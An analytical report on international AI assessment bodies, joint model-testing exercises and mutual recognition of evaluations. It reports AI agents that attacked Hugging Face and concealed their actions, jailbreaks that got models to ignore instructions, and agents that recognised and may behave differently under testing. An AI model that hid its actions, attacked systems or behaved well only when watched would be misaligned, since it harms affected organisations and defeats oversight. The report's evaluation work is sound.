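The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. This protects an adviser who disagrees, but readers cannot learn from it who disagreed or about what.

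The executive summary expresses degrees of confidence in ordinary words. The report states firmly that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Its outlook to 2030 is much less certain, and it calls it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes the harm from scams, blackmail and faked intimate images as well documented, but says that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

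These distinctions are useful, though less precise than the IPCC's. The report also says that AI adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the sentence doesn't show whether "likely" means a probability of 60% or 95%. This edition does offer more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions.

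### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and gave it a broader task, covering the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to TradeArabia's *UN report warns AI is advancing faster than science, regulation*. The Assembly had confirmed the 40 members by February 2026, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

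Governments chose the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but cannot edit what the Panel writes. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the UN secretariat supports the scientific work without directing it.

The first assessment, a preliminary report, appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Global Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

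That rule makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it could keep out an early warning that rests on two or three good studies. IPCC authors can include such a warning and mark it "low confidence". The UN Panel's mandate also includes recording scientific disagreements, which it can do under a consensus rule if the members agree that a question is disputed.

Some of the Panel's findings are firmer than others. It cites "recent estimates" that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Its finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from a single study. The Panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. It also says that the gap between capabilities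 and risk management "may" lead to catastrophic outcomes. A minister who quotes these statements together could easily give the possible catastrophe the same weight as the lack of a guarantee, which is well established.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe case, but the Panel's members conclude that stopping the OpenAI agents does not prove that people will keep control of more capable ones.

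The members see an immediate lesson in the incident, that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. If poor security explains most of the incident, better-isolated test environments would do much to prevent another. But if training produces the unwanted goals, a more capable agent may get around the new barriers too. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far the incidents support the stronger claim, which people can dispute even when they agree on what the agents did.

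The two assessments are not fully independent because they share some of the same people. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN Panel, were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and saves duplicated work, but it partly explains why the two bodies agree when they do.

### Scientific rigour and political legitimacy

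Before the General Assembly settled the UN Panel's design, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving governments more influence. Their paper from an Oxford research programme, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine scientific credibility with political support. They feared that governments would ignore a report they had no part in, but people have little reason to trust conclusions as science if governments write them.

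The paper proposes separate bodies to write and approve the annual report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write it, using the work of four specialist groups. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve the choice of experts and the final text. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. The paper contrasts this with the IPCC, which relies on consensus.

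If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to support an amendment. A single state that disliked a finding about its companies could not remove it, and its objection would appear in a public footnote. This is an advantage over the IPCC's consensus method, under which one state might get such a finding removed. But 27 states could overrule the experts on a point of fact, and the paper does not give the experts a veto. The final report would also need two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block it. The specialist groups could still publish their own drafts, though without the council's backing.

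Morse and colleagues expect the council's support to bring a report more publicity and influence on policy. They also want the leading AI countries on the council, because leaving them out would damage its credibility. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not test them.

The General Assembly gave more weight to scientific independence. It appointed 40 individuals and did not create a council of states to approve their reports. This keeps diplomats from voting on facts and makes publication much faster. But no government has accepted the findings, so a government that dislikes them can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 people. An IPCC summary is harder to dismiss this way because the government's own delegates approved every line.

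Barring governments from editing the text does not remove every doubt about independence, because experts also have employers and may have research funders. The Oxford design would have excluded people with current industry ties from the main committee and allowed at most three such people in each specialist group. Shortly after the UN Panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

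### When only the developer has the evidence

Climate scientists can check one another's work because many institutions run thermometers and satellites and share the data. In AI, some of the most important evidence exists only inside the companies that built the models. A developer knows how an unreleased model behaved in training and which safety tests it failed, but outsiders usually know only what the company publishes. The UN Panel found that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data disclosed by companies, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

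The September brief shows how much a scientific panel can learn under these conditions. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the independent evaluation group METR, and wider research. These sources were better than OpenAI's account alone, because Hugging Face was the victim and had its own records, and METR had itself examined the agents' behaviour. But the brief was possible only because the incident had become public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the Panel might never have heard of them, and a General Assembly resolution cannot compel a company to hand over its logs.

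Supporters of scientific panels have so far responded by inviting outside experts and companies to contribute. In September 2026 Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes, to engage with the UN Panel, as WAM (2026) reported. Morse and colleagues suggested a standing industry council that would meet at least three times a year. They think companies would be more inclined to share what they know if asked regularly. Companies on the council could also add a footnote to the annual report, but only if they all agreed.

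Regular contact with companies would probably bring in more information, especially about general trends, which companies can discuss without revealing much. It would help much less with embarrassing test results, which companies have good reason to withhold. A panel that depends on voluntary disclosure is likely to see evidence skewed in the developers' favour, and it cannot easily tell by how much. It can still state which conclusions rest on company data alone, so that governments give them less weight.

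Pooled incident reports could be more valuable than any single disclosure. The UN Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough AI failures to identify every emerging pattern. Three developers might each record one case of an agent hiding its actions and treat it as a curiosity. A panel that saw all three cases would have reason to suspect the training methods the developers share.

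### When the evidence is out of date

The IPCC takes six years or more to complete a full round of assessments. Its 2021 volume, published in August, covered only studies accepted for publication by the end of January. That half-year delay matters little for a subject like global average temperature, which changes slowly.

Delay matters a great deal when assessing AI agents. If the length of software task they can complete doubles every seven months, the slow end of the UN Panel's range, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of more than three. If it doubles every four months, the factor is eight. Over the six years of an IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would multiply the length of task more than a thousandfold. The trend may not hold for that long, but scientists assessing AI clearly cannot copy the IPCC's timetable.

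Both assessments call the result an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who wait for firm evidence may act too late, but the *International AI Safety Report* adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

Scientists have responded mainly by publishing shorter texts more often. The *International AI Safety Report* had two brief updates in late 2025, between its first and second editions. Morse and colleagues proposed half-yearly reports from each specialist group, updates six months later and special reports on urgent topics. The UN Panel publishes thematic briefs between its annual reports. Its September brief came out about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became known and within weeks of METR's findings. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and will post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below, so that readers can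 see what has changed.

An assessment written in two months cannot go through the kind of review the IPCC uses, in which authors answer tens of thousands of comments on a single volume. A quick brief on one incident also rests on few sources, so an error in one of them could change the conclusion. The Panel limited this risk by declining to give probabilities and by separating what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents. Line-by-line approval by governments would be the hardest step to fit into a two-month timetable.

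The problem is less serious than the doubling times suggest, because some findings go out of date more slowly than others. The half-hour programming task showed what AI could do at one point in time, and any minister who relies on it for long will underestimate the technology. But the UN Panel also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. That finding will probably still be true when the panel's first comprehensive report appears in 2027, and it is more directly relevant to whether those countries need an outside assessor.

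### From shared evidence to shared action

People who argue for these bodies often assume, without saying so, that governments will find it easier to act together once they agree on the facts. The UN Panel's co-chairs called their report a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, and the Global Dialogue received it as a starting point for discussion. The assumption is plausible where governments disagree because they have different information, but it fails where they know the same things and want different results.

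The history of climate policy suggests that shared scientific evidence can help governments negotiate agreements but does not ensure that emissions fall. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, informed negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention. The second came out two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and the fifth was completed a year before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Negotiators could argue about whether to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees because scientists had explained how the effects would differ. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but greater scientific certainty did not reduce them.

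In October 2018, governments approved, line by line, the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming. At the climate conference in Katowice two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report. All four had been able to take part in approving the summary. Their objection probably had more to do with their interests than with a lack of information, since all four are large producers of oil or gas and welcoming the report would have added to the pressure to cut emissions.

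Governments can act without firm evidence. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before scientists had fully established what caused the hole over Antarctica. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and substitutes were within reach, so acting early was relatively cheap.

AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but it is closer to oil because those companies and their home governments expect enormous profits and strategic advantages from it. The United States and China can both read the UN Panel's reports and still refuse outside checks on their own developers, because each fears that the other would gain from the delay. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, one speaker described the *International AI Safety Report* as a "ground truth" and then called for stronger political will to act on it, which suggests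 that the report's supporters know shared evidence does not create the will to act.

So far there is little sign that the AI assessments have changed any government's position. The September brief came out on the same day as the Call for Control, and Guterres welcomed both in one statement. The brief can hardly have persuaded the leaders who had already signed the Call, unless they saw a draft. It may have helped them win more supporters that autumn, but the incidents themselves may also have helped.

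For assurance, the most useful part of the climate precedent may be the IPCC's methods for calculating national greenhouse gas emissions, which are little known outside the field. Countries use these methods when they report under the Paris Agreement, so a government that distrusts another's climate policy can still compare the two countries' emissions figures. AI has no equivalent manual yet. The common framework promised in the Paris Call could become one, but its signatories will first have to agree on what makes two test results comparable.

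## Comparable tests: when two countries' results measure the same thing

Suppose institutes in two countries each test how well the same model can break into computer networks. One reports that it succeeds on 60% of the tasks, and the other 50%. The gap could be due to chance, or one institute may have given the model more attempts, better instructions or easier networks. A health ministry in a third country that reads both reports cannot tell whether the institutes disagree about the model until it knows which explanation is right.

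Two results are *comparable* if a difference between them reflects the models and not just the way the institutes ran their tests. When both institutes tested the same model, comparable results should agree within their stated margins of error.

*Repeatability* is a weaker property. A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets about the same result each time it uses the same set-up. An institute that measures 60%, 61% and 59% on three runs has a repeatable test, but a second institute might still get 50% with its own set-up.

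*Validity* means that the test measures what matters. Two institutes could agree exactly on how often a model solves puzzles from a student hacking competition, and the ministry would still not know how well the model could attack a hospital's computer systems. An institute can check repeatability on its own, but it needs a partner to check comparability. It needs evidence from outside the laboratory, such as records of real attacks, to check validity.

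### Sixty per cent against fifty

Say that each institute drew 200 tasks independently from the same large pool and allowed one attempt at each. It counted 120 successes in one case and 100 in the other. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves a result, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks:

- first institute: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.0346, or about 3.5 percentage points
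- second institute: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.0354, also about 3.5 points
- the difference between them: √(0.0346² + 0.0354²) = 0.0495, or about 5 points.

The 95% interval for the difference is 10 ± 1.96 × 4.95 points, or 0.3 to 19.7 points. The interval just excludes zero, so the institutes probably do differ, but the difference could be anything from trivial to almost 20 points.

Calibration laboratories use a slightly different figure, the normalised error. Each laboratory states an expanded uncertainty, usually twice its standard error, which here is 6.9 points for one institute and 7.1 for the other. The normalised error is the difference between the results divided by the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties: 10 / √(6.93² + 7.07²) = 1.01. Laboratories usually treat anything up to 1 as agreement, so these two results narrowly fail. They would have passed, at 0.96, if the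 first institute had counted 119 successes instead of 120. A value this close to the limit is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't show which institute is right.

The calculation also covers only random sampling error, whereas a calibration laboratory has to include every source of error it knows about. Suppose both institutes had learned from experience that their choice of instructions and scoring adds a standard uncertainty of 5 points to each result. The normalised error would fall to 0.58 and the results would agree comfortably, but only because both institutes had acknowledged that their figures are imprecise.

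The protocol, the full set of rules for running and scoring a test, can affect results far more than sampling error does. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task at each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt per task will report about 20%. Another institute allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so this institute reports about 89%. Both results are correct under their own protocols. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the 20% figure is under 3 points, while the difference in protocol moves the result by 69 points. Testing more tasks would not close that gap.

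The jump depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts also yield 20%. Real tasks seem to lie in between. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on two models that had ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 tasks, and the other did so in 45. A ministry that knows only the single-attempt figure therefore cannot work out the ten-attempt figure.

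### How measurement institutes compare results

National measurement institutes, which maintain their countries' standards for mass, length, time and other quantities, faced the same problem long before AI. In 1999 the institutes of 38 countries signed the CIPM MRA, an arrangement to recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates. About a hundred countries now take part. A factory in Brazil can use a scale calibrated by a German laboratory because both countries' institutes have compared their measurements.

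National measurement institutes compare their measurements by testing the same object. One institute, the pilot, circulates an object such as a set of steel weights among the participants. Each measures the weights with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty before it sees anyone else's result. The pilot measures the weights again when they return, in case they have worn or picked up dirt. The participants then agree on a reference value and publish how far each institute's result was from it. An institute whose result is too far off has to find the cause, state a larger uncertainty or withdraw its claim. Experts from other countries also review each institute's claims and quality system before the claims enter a public database.

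The participants can use different balances and methods, because a weight has the same mass on any balance. A model's success rate is more like the hardness of steel. Engineers test hardness by pressing a hard point into the metal and measuring the dent, and the result depends on the shape of the point, the load and how long they apply it. Measurement institutes had to agree on those details before they could compare results. AI institutes are in the same position, since "the ability to break into a network" has no numerical value until somebody fixes the tools, the time and the number of attempts. They need an agreed procedure and then rounds of comparison. The Network is the body that has tried to provide both.

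### From safety institutes to a measurement network

The Network dates its founding to its first meeting, in November 2024. It has ten members: the United States and Canada; Britain, France and the European Union; Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia; and Kenya, the only one in Africa. China and India are not members.

Until December 2025 the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name omits "safety" and "institutes". The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change probably made membership easier to defend in Washington. The new name also describes the work more precisely, because a measurement body can report how often a model does something without deciding whether that is safe enough. But a network for measuring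 advanced AI has less reason than a safety network to measure the most dangerous abilities first.

That same month members met researchers and companies in San Diego, and in February 2026 they published what they agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles. Evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before they start
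- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state uncertainties and design tests that hold up outside the laboratory
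- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of these. Two institutes might still differ on the questions that members had not settled: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first on a limited budget, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than a model.

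Individual members have since taken up three of these questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote on testing whole systems. France's advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a result is meant to inform, and to run light tests before deep ones. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as data sets on chemical weapons. Its position makes sense, but it means outsiders will find it hardest to repeat the tests that matter most to governments.

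### What the 2026 guidance asks of evaluators

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It gives third-party evaluators voluntary advice on tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should define the ability in terms of tasks, state what the test leaves out, and explain why the tasks bear on real use. For example, "the share of these simulated hospital networks that the model enters within two hours" is specific enough for a second institute to check that it is measuring the same thing, whereas "cyber capability" is too loose.

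**Inference settings.** These settings control how a model produces its answers, and include the temperature, which governs how random the output is, and the reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem. The evaluator should record and justify the settings, and record whether the developer's safeguards were on. The company that hosts the model can also affect the results, because hosts sometimes compress a model to save computing power. Two institutes that name the same model may therefore have tested versions of unequal ability.

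**Elicitation** is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability, or whatever level of ability the test is about. The evaluator might rewrite unclear instructions or adjust the reasoning effort. With too little elicitation, the model looks weaker than it is. It can look stronger than it is when evaluators tune their instructions on the same tasks they later report, since the result then reflects how well the instructions fit those tasks. To avoid this, the Network recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result.

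The split would leave an institute with 200 tasks only about 50 for the figure it publishes. Its standard error at 60% would double to about 7 points, so the gap between 60% and 50% in the earlier example would no longer count as a disagreement. The Network notes that the percentages for the split are a rule of thumb and that an evaluator with a very large stock of tasks can tune on a smaller share.

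The Network says evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders when they compare models. It allows more freedom in how the models produce their answers. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best may give them different instructions, because instructions that suit one model may hold another back. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its judgements.

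Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and the grader's assessments, together with the model version, the host, the settings and the exact version of the test software. A foreign institute with these logs could grade the answers again by its own standards without running the model. That may be the easiest way for a country without much computing power to check someone else's result.

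The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a human user. A test with untrained volunteers and simulated hospital networks falls into that last group. The signatories of the Paris Call, who want to test for malicious use and loss of control, will need much more than this document. The UK AI Security Institute says members will next work on agents in particular.

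### Three joint tests

Network members had begun testing models together before they wrote the guidance. They have published three exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Test | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia in one language each |
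| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents, July 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks from two public collections | Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office |

The multilingual exercise ran in February 2025, alongside one on cybersecurity. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models. An AI judge and human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English.

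Individual figures varied much more. When Japan's institute ran the models itself, attempts to trick one of them into ignoring its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. A Japanese official who relied on the English result would have badly underestimated the risk.

The exercise on fraud and data leaks tested agents that could use simulated tools to search files, send messages or transfer money. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing outright, and a harmless one by finishing it safely or asking for missing information. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%, while the smaller one averaged about 23%. Both did worse than the models in the multilingual exercise, which Seah and colleagues take as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and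 pass criteria all differed. The low pass rates also partly reflect limited ability, since agents failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

### Why the results diverged

The choice of grader produced some of the largest gaps. Japan's annotators and the AI judge assessed the same 400 answers from one model. The judge rejected 41 and the humans rejected 81, including all of the judge's 41. For the same answers, an institute that relied on the judge would have reported that 10% were unacceptable, while one that used people would have reported 20%. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

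Grading agents was even harder. One AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

Human annotators disagree too. An English and a French annotator read nearly identical answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the details were specific enough to help an offender. Some differences between countries are legitimate. One prompt asked for copyrighted poetry, but T.S. Eliot's work is out of copyright in Canada, so the request was not an offence under Canadian law. A common grading rule could settle how specific an answer must be to count as harmful, but it should not remove differences in law, and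 a comparable report would have to state which country's law the annotators applied.

Translation also caused problems. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds innocent. Still, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different grades, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the cases to real differences in what the model wrote.

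In the hacking exercise, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see what affected success. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on one task collection by about 39%. The other model's score barely changed, probably because it ran with two further settings that limited randomness. Two institutes could therefore both report "temperature 1.0" and still have run quite different tests.

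Faults in the test software also caused some failures. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the model needed a file from the internet that its test environment could not reach, though the file opened in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around many of these faults, so the faults did not necessarily cause every failure the search flagged.

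Other changes made little difference. Changing the instructions or removing one of the model's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process in one attempt barely helped. The choice of task collection had by far the largest effect. With the standard instructions, one model solved about 68% of tasks in the easier collection and 11% in the harder one. This suggests that institutes need not match every detail of a protocol, though results from two models are limited evidence for deciding which details they can ignore.

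### Who held the measuring equipment

A measurement institute earns recognition by doing its own measurement of a weight that travels between institutes. In most of the Network's joint work, by contrast, one institute ran the models and the others translated, annotated and analysed. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record each member's role. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented model run in any of the three exercises.

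Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, in the agents exercise. But Singapore ran those tasks, and annotators and judges assessed them within Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with independence, argue that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The same division of labour also limits what the exercises can show about comparability. If Singapore runs a test in ten languages, the results are consistent because one laboratory produced them, and they don't show whether a laboratory in Nairobi or Ottawa would have obtained the same figures.

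Canada is rich, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The records contain no evidence of whether either country wanted a larger role. The arrangement was also efficient. The members aimed to improve their methods rather than to prove that their laboratories agree, and native speakers were better able than anyone in Singapore to notice a bad translation.

Japan and Australia came closest to a comparison between laboratories in the multilingual exercise. They repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings in slightly different computing environments to see whether this affected the results. In a full comparison modelled on those of the measurement institutes, all ten members would run the same model on the same tasks, submit their results before seeing the others', and publish the normalised errors.

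### Where a model differs from a steel weight

Such a round would work only if the model stayed the same throughout. A developer can change a commercial model between one institute's test and the next, and the host can alter how it runs. Institutes can avoid much of this by using open-weight models, as they did in the multilingual and hacking exercises. Anyone can download and keep these models' files, so each institute can hold an identical copy, though it can still set up the software badly. The Network suggests checking for such faults by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This is practical, but an institute that adjusts its set-up until its results match those scores is no longer fully independent of the developer.

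Once a test task is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. Evaluators who keep their tasks secret avoid this but make it harder for others to repeat the test. Institutes could share secret tasks among themselves, which would help ten governments, but the rest would have to trust those governments' results.

More fundamentally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the exercise on fraud and data leaks, agents showed awareness of being tested in at least seven English cases. One invented a false identity as instructed, then remarked that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. A model can also notice a test without writing anything about it, and the Network calls measuring such unstated awareness an open research problem.

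Agreement between laboratories does not show that their results are valid if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. Ten institutes could obtain the same reassuring figure, with a normalised error close to zero, and all be wrong about how the model behaves in a hospital. An institute with a more realistic simulation might find more misbehaviour than its partners and look like the outlier, even though its result is the only valid one. A network that treated disagreement simply as error would push that institute to bring its results closer to the average.

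Good results also generalise less in AI testing than in metrology. An institute that weighs one kilogram accurately can probably weigh two, but agreement between institutes on one collection of hacking tasks is weak evidence that they would agree on fraud in Telugu, where the graders themselves are unreliable. Measurement institutes can wait years before repeating a comparison, while AI institutes would have to repeat theirs often because developers replace leading models within months and testing methods also change. These comparisons could reasonably establish that a laboratory follows a procedure competently, which is close to accreditation, but not that its figure for next year's model will be correct.

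### Is the Network's coordination still real?

Some observers doubt that the members still work together seriously. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost writes that the Network's coordinating function is "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. Rost makes the remark briefly in a paper that rates six ways of governing AI, and stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

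The American account is very different. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the Network, hosted the San Diego meeting and saw many of its own efforts reflected in the consensus. NIST also promises to keep advocating US interests in the Network and links its participation to countering "authoritarian influence". NIST is not a neutral source here, because it was describing its own importance and explaining to its government why an international body deserved its time.

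The other documents support part of each account. As Rost says, the United States did not take part in the July 2025 agents exercise, which nine members carried out. But the United States clearly influenced the written work. The July 2026 guidance, which came out after Rost's paper, builds on draft NIST guidelines and refers readers to them at almost every step. In the hacking exercise, the institutes used CAISI's version of one task collection. The network also coordinates to some extent, since it agrees on common methods and publishes them.

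Rost's criticism fits the joint tests better. Writing in November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, so the lull includes all the members, not just the United States. The members have written a good deal since then about how to test. A foreign ministry that wants to rely on one member's figures needs recent evidence that other members get the same results, and for American models it would want those members to include CAISI.

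## Mutual recognition: when one country relies on another's assessment

Even if two countries' institutes got the same result from every test, a health ministry in one country would still have to decide whether to accept the other country's report and skip its own check. Governments can settle this in advance for a whole class of products by agreeing to accept each other's assessments. *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, treats mutual recognition as one of eleven ways regulators cooperate across borders and describes its pitfalls as well as its benefits.

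The main benefit of mutual recognition is less duplication. If ten developers each sell one model in thirty countries and every country tests every model, that makes 300 assessments. With full recognition, ten would be enough. But countries that stop repeating tests also lose the chance to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose an assessor has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw. The probability that five countries testing independently all miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four of them rely on the fifth, it is 30%. The real difference is smaller, because assessors tend to use similar methods and overlook the same things.

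### What recognition requires

Governments can recognise each other's assessments without having the same rules. Under many trade agreements, a laboratory in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the report. Some governments also harmonise their rules but still insist on checking compliance themselves.

The Network is working on comparable tests, which would make recognition easier but would not require any country to accept another's results. Some countries accept foreign approvals without getting anything in return, as many small countries do with medicines. This needs no negotiation, but it gives the accepting country no right to see the evidence or to be told by the foreign regulator when something goes wrong.

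To have good reason to rely on each other's assessments, governments need a shared requirement, so that both know what a pass means. They also need competent assessors and an independent way to check that competence. Each government must be able to suspend recognition quickly, without first proving its case to the other. In the hospital example, the two governments would have to agree in writing how much help with a break-in is too much. The ministry would also want the right to send experts to watch the foreign laboratory at work.

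Three existing systems meet these conditions in different ways.

| System | What assessors examine | Shared requirement | Who checks the assessors | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria arrangement | The security of an IT product | The Common Criteria standard and, for many products, a detailed profile | A national certification body, which experts from other members review | 36 countries in August 2025 |
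| Medical Device Single Audit Program | A device maker's quality system | ISO 13485 and each country's own rules | The regulators, jointly | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States |
| International accreditation | The competence of laboratories and certifiers | A separate ISO/IEC standard for each kind of body | National accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another | More than a hundred accreditation bodies |

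### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. According to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), they grew out of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book". Officials harmonised it with European and Canadian standards in the 1990s so that vendors would not face a different process in every country.

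A company that wants a certificate for a firewall first writes a security target, a document that sets out which threats the firewall should resist and how. It then pays a licensed laboratory to examine the design, test the product and look for weaknesses. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which the other members recognise. The depth of the examination depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which ranges from EAL1, which involves basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires the developer to verify the design mathematically.

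Only some members issue certificates. The Common Criteria portal's *News and Events* listed 18 such "authorising" schemes in March 2023. The other members, including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Ukraine, only "consume" certificates, so recognition is one-sided for them in practice, though they have seats on the management committee. Before a country can start issuing certificates, experts from other members closely observe one of its evaluations. The arrangement has no inspectorate of its own to monitor laboratories after that.

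Until 2014 members recognised certificates up to EAL4, whatever the security target contained. Each company wrote its own target, so two firewalls could both hold an EAL4 certificate even though the laboratories had checked different functions. *As You Like It!*, an article by atsec, a company that runs security laboratories, explains that a buyer had to be an expert to see what such a certificate covered. The higher levels also depend more on the evaluator's judgement, which is hard for another country to check.

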